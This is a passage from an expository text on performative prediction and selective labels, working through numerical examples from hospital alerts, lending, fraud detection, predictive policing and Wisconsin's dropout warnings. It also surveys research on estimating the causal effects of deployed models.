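The alert then stays off every fourth year. The predictions and the long-run average of the outcomes both approach 25%, so the mixture of models is stable. Pooling has removed the swings between 20% and 40%, but a quarter of the high-risk patients still go untreated.

Such a mixture would help later analysis by restoring overlap. If the hospital chose a model at random for each patient, some high-risk patients would receive treatment and others would not. But the hospital would then be withholding an effective treatment from some patients to stabilise its predictions.

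Having to deploy many models is a practical obstacle. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments their method needs grows roughly as d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. Reducing that error from 0.01 to 0.001 requires about one and a half times as many deployments, whereas the earlier guarantees require at least ten times as many.

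They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high precision is needed. A model with 100 parameters could need several hundred deployments, too many for a hospital that retrains once a year.

Under the older conditions, with εβ/γ no greater than 1, the organisation can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters. Averaging fails on the ward because the average prediction of 25% triggers the alert for every patient, so 20% of patients deteriorate and the prediction is wrong again.

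### Accurate predictions and good outcomes

Performative stability and performative risk both describe how well a model predicts. Neither accounts for how many patients deteriorate unless the loss includes it. Liley and colleagues instead define the aim as minimizing bad outcomes with a limited amount of treatment. They show that naive updating does not generally achieve this even when it converges, and that the most accurate score is not necessarily the best one for guiding treatment.

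Sometimes the same model meets both aims. On the ward with the 25% threshold, the model with the lowest performative risk predicts exactly 25%, just high enough to trigger the alert and only five points above the 20% of patients who then deteriorate. Its squared-error loss is 0.1625, and every high-risk patient receives treatment.

They can also conflict completely. In the earlier example, a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If 40% of patients with a certain condition would survive with ECMO and none would survive without it, the hospital could end up with either of two stable models.

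| Predicted survival | ECMO | Actual survival | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Given | 40% | 0.24 |
| 0% | Withheld | 0% | 0 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining would leave both unchanged. Every patient dies under the second model, whereas survival under the first is uncertain. The second model's outcomes are therefore easier to predict, which makes it performatively optimal, and a hospital that chose between the two by accuracy would pick it.

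## Outcomes recorded only where the system looks

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, whereas the hospital that withheld ECMO because of a poor forecast still had a record of what happened to each patient. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the problem of selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a bank that blocks a new account never finds out whether the owner would have used it for fraud.

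A lender that records repayment only for the loans it makes can test whether to lend less, but not whether to lend more. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to improve its microlending decisions with machine learning. When the model rejected someone a loan officer had approved, the company could check the repayment records to see which of them was right. When the model approved someone the officer had refused, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment record to check.

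### How a wrong refusal lasts

Suppose a lender makes ten trial loans to each of three groups, then lends only to groups with an estimated repayment rate of at least 80%. Each year, 100 people from each group apply.

| Group | Would repay | Repaid, of ten trial loans | Loans in year 1 | Estimate after year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9 | 100 | 99 of 110 (90%) |
| B | 90% | 7 | 0 | 7 of 10 (70%) |
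| C | 60% | 9 | 100 | 69 of 110 (63%) |

The lender overestimated group C's repayment rate, but it corrects the estimate within a year, after 40 defaults. It also underestimated group B's rate, because the trial loans happened to go badly. With nothing to correct it, that estimate stays at 70%, and every year the lender turns away 90 people who would have repaid.

The usual accuracy checks would miss this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that, with the data available to it, a bank can measure a model's error only among the applicants it accepted. From the second year, this lender accepts only group A, for which its estimate is correct.

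Retraining can also turn a mild preference into an extreme one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. One in ten applicants has a feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can be anything from zero to a fixed maximum. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

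Any θ above zero excludes the applicants with x = −1. All the accepted applicants repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model predicts 95% repayment for the accepted applicants and 5% for the other nine-tenths. With complete data, the best permitted value would be θ = 0, and the lender would accept everyone. The applicants' behaviour never changes, so the failure comes entirely from the missing outcomes. It is extreme partly because a single parameter sets both predictions, so evidence that one group repays lowers the prediction for the other. A model with a separate estimate for each group would leave the refused group's estimate unchanged, as happened to group B.

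Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases it lacks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such methods often cannot solve this problem, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. If these experts always refuse a certain kind of case, there are no accepted cases of that kind to weight. The paper proposes using the experts' agreement instead, in effect assuming that the cases they consistently refuse would have turned out badly. This is reasonable when the experts have good grounds for refusing, but for group B it would add the lender's mistake to the training data.

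### Blocked accounts counted as fraud

Banks often fill the gap in a similar way, by assigning a fraud label to every application that a fraud model blocked and training later models on those labels, as Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, and its model blocks 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants. Any fraud the model misses comes to light later. The bank's records will then contain 100 real frauds and 495 honest people labelled as fraudsters, so about five-sixths of the fraud labels are wrong.

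The bank trains a new model on these labels and again sets the threshold to block 5% of applicants recorded as honest. If similar people apply, the new model will block 470 of the remaining 9,405. It has also learned to block people like the 495, so it could block 965 honest applicants in total, nearly 10%. The bank would still believe the rate was 5%, because it counts the 495 as fraudsters. After another round, the true rate could exceed 14%.

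Pombal and colleagues simulated this process with more than 500,000 applications to a large retail bank over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a model, labelled everyone it blocked as a fraudster, moved forward a month and trained the next one. The fourth model flagged 30% of honest older applicants, up from 8%, while the target on the bank's validation data remained 5%.

The researchers also tried setting a separate threshold for each age group so that the models would wrongly flag the same share of each. The groups' true rates of wrong flags still tended to drift apart, because the thresholds relied on the same false labels. Dropping older training data seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and true rates but widen the one between age groups.

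In a second experiment, Pombal and colleagues added two artificial features that made fraud easy to detect in one group, then made the features useless, as if fraudsters had adapted. The models had relied so heavily on these features that they failed to learn some useful patterns in the rest of the data.

### More watching, more recorded events

Uneven detection is harder to notice than the blank left by a refused loan, because an event that nobody looked for is often recorded as one that did not happen. Suppose two wards each have 100 patients, 20 of whom have an infection. If staff test a random 80 patients on one ward and a random 20 on the other, they will find about 16 infections on the first and 4 on the second. A model trained on these records would learn that infection is four times as common on the first ward, and the hospital might respond by testing there even more. Similarly,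 a bank that reviews some accounts more closely than others will find more fraud in those accounts.

Uneven testing also distorts measures of accuracy. Medical statisticians have studied this as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). On the hypothetical ward, suppose that nobody has treated the patients and that deterioration shows up only in a blood test. Staff test all 100 flagged patients and find 40 cases, then test 100 of the 900 unflagged patients and find 2. The alert appears to have caught 40 of 42 cases, or 95%. But if the untested patients have the same rate of cases as the unflagged patients who were tested, the unflagged group contains 18 cases, and the alert's true sensitivity is 40 of 58, or 69%.

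If staff chose those 100 unflagged patients at random, each represents nine unflagged patients, and multiplying the 2 cases found by 9 gives the 18 cases that the alert missed. If staff instead tested the patients who looked most ill, they might find 9 cases, and the same calculation would give 81. The correction works only if tested and untested patients are exchangeable.

Police records from Oakland, California, suggest how uneven detection can be. The neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents had 609, while one chosen at random had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. But estimates based on public health surveys put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Some of the difference in the records could be real, since drug use at home is less visible to police than drug dealing on the street.

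### The urn model of predictive policing

These figures come from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which uses them to study software that decides where to send patrols. Police learn of some crimes from residents' reports and discover others on patrol. The simplest version of the paper's model includes only crimes discovered on patrol and has one officer for two neighbourhoods.

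1. An urn contains red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B, in proportion to the crimes recorded in each.
2. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that neighbourhood and returns the ball to the urn.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds a ball of the same colour. The chance of a discovery equals the neighbourhood's true crime rate.
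4. The next day's draw uses the new mix of balls.

Suppose a police department wants each neighbourhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Each day it draws a ball from an urn, where each of two colours stands for a neighbourhood, and sends an officer to the one drawn. It puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer records a crime. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the mix of colours eventually settles, but where it settles depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, including 90% to 10%. If the department instead gave each neighbourhood an equal chance of a visit every day, the records would correctly show that the crime rates are equal.

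If the crime rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, so B should get 52.4% of patrols. When half the balls are black, the chance that the next new ball is black is 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), which is also 52.4%. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the officer visits B more often and the chance rises to 54.8%. The odds that a new ball is black are always 1.1 times the ratio of black to red already in the urn, so B's share of patrols keeps growing.

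With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the long-run result would take too long to appear in any real city. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average path, officers would have to discover more than three trillion crimes before 90% of the balls were black. With rates of 10% and 20%, about 9,000 discoveries would be enough. Forgetting old records speeds the process up, because new discoveries then make up a larger share of the urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using the Oakland figures and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. The neighbourhood with the most crime ended up with all the patrols.

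Residents' reports slow the runaway feedback because they come in no matter where the officer is sent. The table gives the long-run share of patrols sent to the neighbourhood with more crime. The values in the last column come from Ensign and colleagues' formula, with reports and discoveries weighted equally.

| Neighbourhoods compared | Share of crime | Discoveries only | Discoveries and reports |
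|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of 11% and 10% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| Oakland: most and second-most recorded incidents | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| Oakland: most recorded incidents and random choice | 61% | 100% | 66% |

In these examples, reports remove most of the error, provided that residents report crime at its true rate. The researchers emphasise that some error remains even with reports.

### Down-weighting discoveries

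To correct the process, the department discards a larger share of the discoveries from the neighbourhood it patrols more. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a crime rate of 10%, and over 1,000 days the officer spends 900 in A and 100 in B. The officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department keeps each discovery from A with probability 10% and each one from B with probability 90%, it keeps about 9 from each.

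This correction works for any mix of balls. If a is A's share of patrols, the chance of adding a ball for A on a given day is a × (crime rate in A) × (1 − a). For B, it is (1 − a) × (crime rate in B) × a. Both products contain a × (1 − a), so new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of its neighbourhood's chance of a patrol would have the same effect without discarding data. Reports need no such correction, because they do not depend on where the officer is.

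Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime raises the chance of more crimes nearby. They ran 300 one-year simulations in which PredPol learned from the previous 180 days of Oakland data. With unfiltered discoveries, patrol shares fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the true proportions. With the correction, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the right level.

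Real police data differ from the model in ways that could make the correction fail. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If A's residents distrust the police and report half as many crimes, down-weighting discoveries will not restore the missing reports. Reporting may also depend on where police patrol, though the model assumes it does not. A system trained on burglaries would probably depend less on discoveries than the Oakland simulations do, because burglary victims often call the police, while drug use seldom has a victim to report it.

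The model chooses patrols by chance, so each neighbourhood keeps getting some, but in ordinary use PredPol sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions each day. An area that never gets a patrol has no discoveries, and no weighting can make up for that. The model also holds crime rates fixed, but patrols may deter crime, which would reduce discoveries in heavily patrolled areas and slow the runaway feedback. These simulations show how a feedback loop could develop, but they do not measure how far any real department's patrols have drifted.

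### What lenient judges reveal

Courts have an advantage over the lender and the single patrol officer because many judges decide similar cases, and some are stricter than others. Among judges studied in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), some released more than 90% of defendants and others only 50%. A lenient judge may release a defendant whom a strict judge would jail, and the court then learns what that defendant does after release.

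Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction that uses differences in judges' release rates. Suppose a court assigns 100 defendants at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their hearing. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 miss theirs. To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, the analyst uses it to pick the riskiest 20 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and treats them as jailed. If 9 of those 20 missed their hearing, the remaining 70 include 9 who missed theirs, compared with 13 of the strict judge's 70. The analyst does not have to guess any outcomes, because all 90 defendants were released.

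The comparison requires that cases be assigned to judges at random, or nearly at random. If the lenient judge gets easier cases, the algorithm will look better than it is. The comparison also requires that a defendant's behaviour after release not depend on which judge made the decision. Even then, the analyst can test only policies stricter than the lenient judge's. The 10 defendants whom that judge jailed stay in jail under every policy tested, so the result measures the algorithm combined with the lenient judge's decisions, which may have relied on information missing from the records.

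Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used strategies including the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. In one policy simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may also care about outcomes the algorithm does not predict, such as violent crime or racial inequality. The researchers found reductions in every category of crime, including violence, and showed that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. The gains are simulated, since the algorithm did not decide any of the cases.

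Differences between judges can sometimes reveal more than contraction does. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. With two judges, their formula divides the difference in missed hearings by the difference in releases:

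**(0.18 − 0.13)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.25**

This suggests that 25 of every 100 defendants would miss their hearing if judges released everyone. But the calculation uses only the difference between the judges, so applying it to everyone requires assuming that unrecorded features affecting how much a defendant's release depends on the judge are uncorrelated with the risk of missing a hearing. Chen, Li and Mao consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong and also derive bounds that do not need this assumption. In this example, 18 defendants missed their hearing and 10 stayed in jail, so the true figure must be between 18 and 28 per 100.

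A judge who is more lenient on average may still be stricter with some defendants. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows that this can happen when judges differ in how they observe and interpret evidence. The 20-point difference in release rates would then be the net of changes in both directions, and the 25% figure might not describe any real group of defendants. The range of 18 to 28 would still hold, because it depends only on random assignment and counts of known outcomes.

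A stricter decision-maker's records can narrow such a range. Suppose two teams of loan officers each get 100 randomly assigned applicants. The lenient team approves 70, of whom 18 default and 52 repay, so between 18 and 48 of every 100 applicants would default. The stricter team approves 60, of whom 57 repay, so no more than 43 would default. Together, the records give a range of 18 to 43. D'Amour describes a general version of this result that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed in 2025. It improves on comparing an algorithm only with the most lenient decision-maker.

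All these methods depend on decision-makers disagreeing about similar cases. If a court replaced its judges' varied decisions with a single risk cut-off, it would treat similar defendants more consistently, but it would stop learning about anyone above the cut-off.

### Weaker assumptions, wider answers

Older corrections for selective labels usually assume exchangeability between accepted and refused cases. Much recent work drops this assumption and gives a range instead of a single answer. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, revised November 2025) allows for past decision-makers having acted on information missing from the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges for this situation, and gives a single answer only under exchangeability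 and overlap.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an experiment can identify exactly how an AI system's advice changes human decision-makers' error rates, without assuming exchangeability. Suppose a lender randomly decides which applications its officers assess with the advice. Both sets of applicants should contain the same share of people who would default. If officers with the advice approve three fewer defaulters per 100 applicants, they must also refuse three more. The lender can therefore compare how often officers wrongly approve or refuse applicants with and without the advice, even though it doesn't know what any particular refused applicant would have done. An applicant's outcome must depend only on the decision about that applicant, not on how the officer reached it. If the comparison is with an AI system deciding alone, the lender can calculate only a range, which widens with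 the share of applicants whom officers refuse but the system would accept.

Another approach replaces the missing outcomes with expert judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies it to comatose patients after cardiac arrest, the group for whom Elmer and colleagues collected such judgements. The researchers evaluate a model in the usual way for patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, they compare its predictions with experts' estimates of what would have happened. This avoids assuming that the two groups are alike, but the evaluation is only as reliable as the experts' estimates.

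Valdrighi and colleagues address the lack of overlap caused by a fixed cut-off by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If the lender in the earlier example knew that repayment rates in groups A and B differed by no more than 10 percentage points, it could infer from A's 90% rate that B's was at least 80%, and it would start lending to B again. In general, the method uses accepted applicants to set upper and lower limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. It then trains the model against a near-worst case within those limits, which discourages confident predictions about applicants whose outcomes are unknown.

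They prove that repeated retraining then stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that complete data would produce, as long as the model's influence is weak enough for ordinary retraining to converge. In a simulated credit market with 100,000 applicants per round, the method came closer to that stable model than the other methods tested, including retraining on accepted applicants alone. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining made almost no difference, because the earlier models had rejected the same kinds of applicants.

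The weak point is the limit on how quickly repayment can change from one applicant to the next. The main simulations assumed that the lender knew this limit, though setting it 50% too high or too low barely affected the loss. A lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn the limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment might fall sharply just below the cut-off. In another experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants.

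## Recovering a model's causal effect from deployment records

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A school that receives a dropout warning learns whether the student graduates, but not whether the warning made a difference. With records of thousands of students, it may be possible to estimate the average effect of the warnings without an experiment.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when this works. They want to know the expected outcome for a case with features x if someone set its prediction to a chosen value ŷ:

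**M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]**

An organisation that knew M could judge a new model before deploying it by entering the model's prediction for each case and reading off the expected outcome. In the formula, the prediction itself is the treatment, so the prediction's effect includes everything people do in response. A warning that nobody acts on has no effect, even if good help is available.

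The formula assumes that a prediction changes only the outcome of the case it concerns, not the features of that case or anything about other cases. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this outcome performativity. The assumption fails if applicants change their features to get a better score, or if nurses attend to flagged patients at the expense of others.

### Why a fixed model hides its own effect

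On the ward where treatment rises with the score, the first model gave the 100 sickest patients a score of 40%, and 20% of them deteriorated. One explanation is that their untreated risk is 40% and each point of score lowers it by half a point. Another is that their risk is 20% whatever the score. Both fit the records perfectly, but they imply different outcomes if a new model gives these patients a score of 20%. Under the first explanation, 30% would deteriorate, compared with 20% under the second.

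Records from more patients would not settle the question, because the model is deterministic. Patients with the same features always get the same score, so the hospital never sees how such patients fare under a different one. This is a failure of overlap in which the prediction takes the role of the treatment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that nobody can recover M from such records without further assumptions.

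They also calculate the cost of ignoring the problem. Suppose the prediction shifts the outcome by α times its value, and an analyst learns the relation between features and outcomes while the old model is in use. For squared error, switching to a new model adds:

**extra error = α² × average of (new prediction − old prediction)²**

On the ward, α is −0.5. If the new score is 20 points lower, the extra squared error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, so the analyst's forecast is off by 10 percentage points. If it is 40 points lower, the extra squared error is four times as large and the forecast is off by 20 points. For other losses that meet certain curvature conditions, the extra loss lies between two fixed multiples of this squared error.

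Including the recorded prediction as an input does not always help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census income data, to which they added an artificial effect of predictions. When the deployed model was linear and deterministic, a learner given its predictions attributed the whole outcome to them. When a very different model was deployed, that learner made larger errors than one trained without the predictions.

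### Three ways out

The simplest way to recover a model's causal effect is to use randomness in its predictions. Some organisations add random noise to a model's output to protect privacy, so similar people receive different predictions. If the noise can produce any value, analysts can use the records to evaluate any new model. If it moves predictions by at most three points, they can evaluate only models whose predictions stay within three points of the old ones. But a lender that set interest rates from noisy predictions would charge similar applicants different rates by chance, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently rules this out.

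A second way to recover the effect requires the deployed model to be more complex than the true relation between features and outcome. Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = x² + x. The records then follow the curve 2.5x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that x's direct effect on the outcome is linear can attribute the x² term to the prediction, which gives the correct effect of 0.5.

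But the same curve would appear if the prediction had no effect and the direct relation were curved. The analyst has to use other knowledge to rule this out. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a mismatch between a complex model and the relation it predicts. That is debatable, because developers usually choose a complex model hoping it will match a complex relation.

The remaining option uses predictions that take only a few values, such as "flag" and "no flag". If risk would otherwise change smoothly with a patient's features, a jump at the alert's threshold must come from the flag. To apply the size of that jump to patients far from the threshold, the analyst must also assume that a flag has the same effect on everyone. That assumption fails on a ward where treatment halves risk, because treatment lowers a 60% risk by 30 percentage points but a 25% risk by only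 12.5.

In simulations with 200,000 records, under each of the three conditions, a learner that used the old model's predictions forecast outcomes under a new model about as well as a learner trained on the new model's own data. A small amount of noise was enough. With 5,000 records, errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually. The simulated data were built to meet the assumptions, so these results do not show how often real records meet them.

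### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the system's thresholds to test whether the warnings helped.

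The system put a margin of about three percentage points on either side of each estimate and compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 78.5%. It labeled students high-risk if their whole range fell below the cut-off (an estimate below about 75.5%), low-risk if their whole range lay above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first but did not require it.

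Fewer than 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students. The high-risk students were already more likely to drop out, so this gap does not show that the label harmed them. But a student with an estimate of 75.4% is almost the same as one with 75.6%, and the two get different labels. A regression discontinuity design compares such students in three steps.

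1. The researchers kept only students whose range ended within one percentage point of the cut-off.
2. On each side of the cut-off, they fitted a straight line relating graduation to the score, since students with higher scores graduate more often whatever their label.
3. They measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

The method assumes that, without the labels, the chance of graduating would change smoothly across the cut-off. The data covered about 215,000 eighth-grade students in four year groups, but the comparison used only students near a cut-off in districts whose staff logged on to the system's website at least once a year.

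| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be large, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the warnings may have had no effect. The 75% interval for the high-risk label, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero. This is weak evidence, since a 75% interval would exclude zero a quarter of the time even if the label had no effect.

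Scores did not bunch on one side of the cut-off, as they might have if someone had adjusted them to change students' labels. Students on the two sides were also similar in attendance, race and disability. But the estimate was sensitive to the width of the window. Halving the one-point window raised the estimate to 5.7 points and doubling it lowered the estimate to 2.4, though every interval still included zero.

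The design is also imprecise because it estimates two lines at their ends. If the labels had been assigned by coin flip to the same 1,888 students, and about 80% of them graduated, the interval would have extended about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate instead of 6.8. An effect of 4.8 points would then have been distinguishable from zero.

The researchers also tried the approach of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. The department retrained its models every year, so similar students in different years could get different predictions. If the predictions affected graduation, a new model that used them alongside the students' features should forecast graduation better than one that used the features alone. The two models had almost identical AUCs, 0.863 and 0.862. The warnings may have had no effect, or the predictions may have varied too little between years to reveal one.

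The gap between predicted and actual graduation rates cannot replace these tests, because it can reflect prediction error as well as the effect of warnings. The system consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating, and much of that gap was probably error. Among white students with a predicted chance of about 35%, about 80% graduated, and a warning is unlikely to have raised the rate by 45 points.

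Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin study as evidence that graduation jumps at the cut-off, but the study's own conclusion is weaker. In the conference version, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) still say that their analysis cannot reliably rule out the possibility that there was no benefit.

Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cut-off, not to those with a 40% chance of graduating. It would also measure the effect of the label, not of tutoring or counselling. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. A small effect could therefore mean that the help did not work or that few students got any.

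With such records, an analyst could separate the two. Suppose 20% of students just above the cut-off received tutoring, compared with 60% just below it, and the graduation rate was 4.8 percentage points higher just below it. If the label affected graduation only through tutoring, then tutoring raised the graduation rate by 4.8/0.4 = 12 points among the students who got it because of their label. The calculation also assumes that the label never led a school to withhold tutoring.

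### When staff overrule the model

Counsellors and nurses decide for themselves whether to follow a prediction, often for reasons that no one records. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients with identical recorded features. Half look ill to the nurses and have a 60% risk if untreated. The other half look well and have a 20% risk if untreated. Nurses treat 40 of those who look ill and 10 of those who look well, and treatment halves the risk.

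| Flagged patients | Deteriorate if treated | Deteriorate if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Look ill (50) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Look well (50) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All (100) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

An analyst who has only the bottom row will conclude that treatment barely works. If the nurses had recorded how each patient looked, the analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each group and see that treatment halves the risk in both.

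These overrides confound the effect of the treatment but not of the prediction. A model calculates its prediction from recorded features, so a nurse's private impression of a patient cannot influence it. The Wisconsin researchers could therefore estimate the effect of a label without knowing how counsellors chose whom to help. Overrides do make the prediction's effect smaller, because fewer patients get the recommended treatment.

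The prediction's effect may not last, however. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites an argument that frontline staff may ignore predictions designed to promote social preferences they do not share. If staff come to trust a model less, the same prediction will have a smaller effect. To forecast what will happen if staff respond differently to predictions, a hospital also needs to know the treatment's effect.

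### Comparing the ward with and without the alert

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) treats deployment as a causal domain shift, where a domain is a set of conditions under which data arise. Staff see the model's prediction only in the domain after deployment. Both domains have the same kind of patients, but outcomes can differ because the prediction can influence what staff do once they see it.

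Boeken and colleagues want to estimate three things:

- the deployment effect, which is how much using the system changes the average outcome
- the retraining effect, which is how much replacing the current model with a retrained one would change it
- the baseline predictor, which gives each patient's risk if the system were not in use.

They prove that features and outcomes from one domain are not enough to find any of these without further assumptions. Outcomes recorded before deployment can supply the missing side of the comparison if patients and other care have not changed since. To find the retraining effect, the hospital would need outcomes under the new model, which it does not have until it deploys that model.

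They solve this by finding what they call a domain pivot, a set of recorded variables that makes the outcome independent of whether the system is in use. In the example above, the pivot is the patient's features, how the patient looks and whether staff give treatment. If the alert matters only because it changes who gets treated, then a treated patient who looks ill has a 30% risk with or without the alert.

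The hospital then needs to know whom staff would treat without the alert. It can find out while the alert is running, by asking nurses to record their intended treatment before they see the prediction. Suppose they would treat 20 of the 50 patients who look ill and none of those who look well. The expected number of deteriorations without the alert is:

**20 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.20 = 34**

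With the alert, 27 patients deteriorate, so it prevents 7. If nobody had recorded how the patients looked, the analyst would have to use the rates in the table's bottom row. Those would give 20 × 0.26 + 80 × 0.28 = 27.6, and the alert would appear to prevent fewer than one.

The baseline predictor would estimate these patients' risk at 34%, while a model naively retrained on the alert's records would estimate it at 27%. Both figures are below the patients' untreated risk of 40%, because nurses would treat some of them even without the alert.

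A hospital can also estimate an alert's effect before deploying it. Boeken and colleagues suggest showing one doctor the prediction and recording the treatment that doctor would prescribe, while a second doctor, who has not seen the prediction, makes the actual decision. This method requires overlap, meaning that every combination of patient and treatment that would occur with the alert must already occur without it. The overlap requirement would not be met in the example, because the alert leads nurses to treat some patients who look well, whom nobody treated before.

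The main simulated example in the paper has the same problem. Boeken and colleagues report that deploying a model would reduce the rate of bad outcomes by 47 percentage points, and that replacing it with a naively retrained one would raise the rate by the same amount. But in their simulation, nobody receives the protective action before deployment, so the earlier records contain no information about its effect. After deployment, every high-risk case receives it. The estimates must therefore depend on assumptions in the regression, not on comparable cases.

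Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that a domain pivot can be hard to measure, and that before deployment nobody can test whether a proposed pivot is valid. Stated intentions may also be unreliable. A nurse who knows an alert is coming may think less carefully about the first answer, and one who has worked with the alert for a year may have learned to anticipate it.

### Testing whether predictions have any effect

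Sometimes an organisation only needs to know whether predictions influence outcomes at all. Comparing cases with favourable and unfavourable predictions cannot show this, because the model sorts cases by risk. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that avoids this problem by assigning predictions at random, as with the bank's loan applicants.

The number of cases needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks. Their formula for the size of each group is:

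**N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]**

Here a and b are the outcome rates under the two predictions, and 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. For rates of 10% and 11%, N is about 7,200, compared with 98 for the bank's rates of 10% and 20%. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

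They tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test found that position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000 records. The example is also an imperfect fit because an item's position is an action by the shop, not a prediction about the customer.

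A positive result shows that predictions affect outcomes, but predictions can still do harm when the experiment finds no average effect. If a warning helps half of the students and discourages the other half by the same amount, the overall graduation rate will not change. Randomizing predictions also gives some people false ones, which may be acceptable when deciding where to display a shirt but not when treating a patient in intensive care.

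### What a log must contain

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that public data sets rarely include the predictions in force when the data were collected. Without them, an analyst cannot separate a model's influence from that of the features it used. The analyst also needs to know what happened between the prediction and the outcome.

| What to record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| The prediction, the features behind it, the model version and any cut-off | To find similar cases that received different predictions |
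| Whether staff saw the prediction, and when | To separate predictions that staff ignored from those they never saw |
| The action taken and, where possible, the action intended beforehand | To tell whether the prediction changed anyone's decision |
| What staff knew that the model did not, including the reason for any override | To compare treated and untreated cases fairly |

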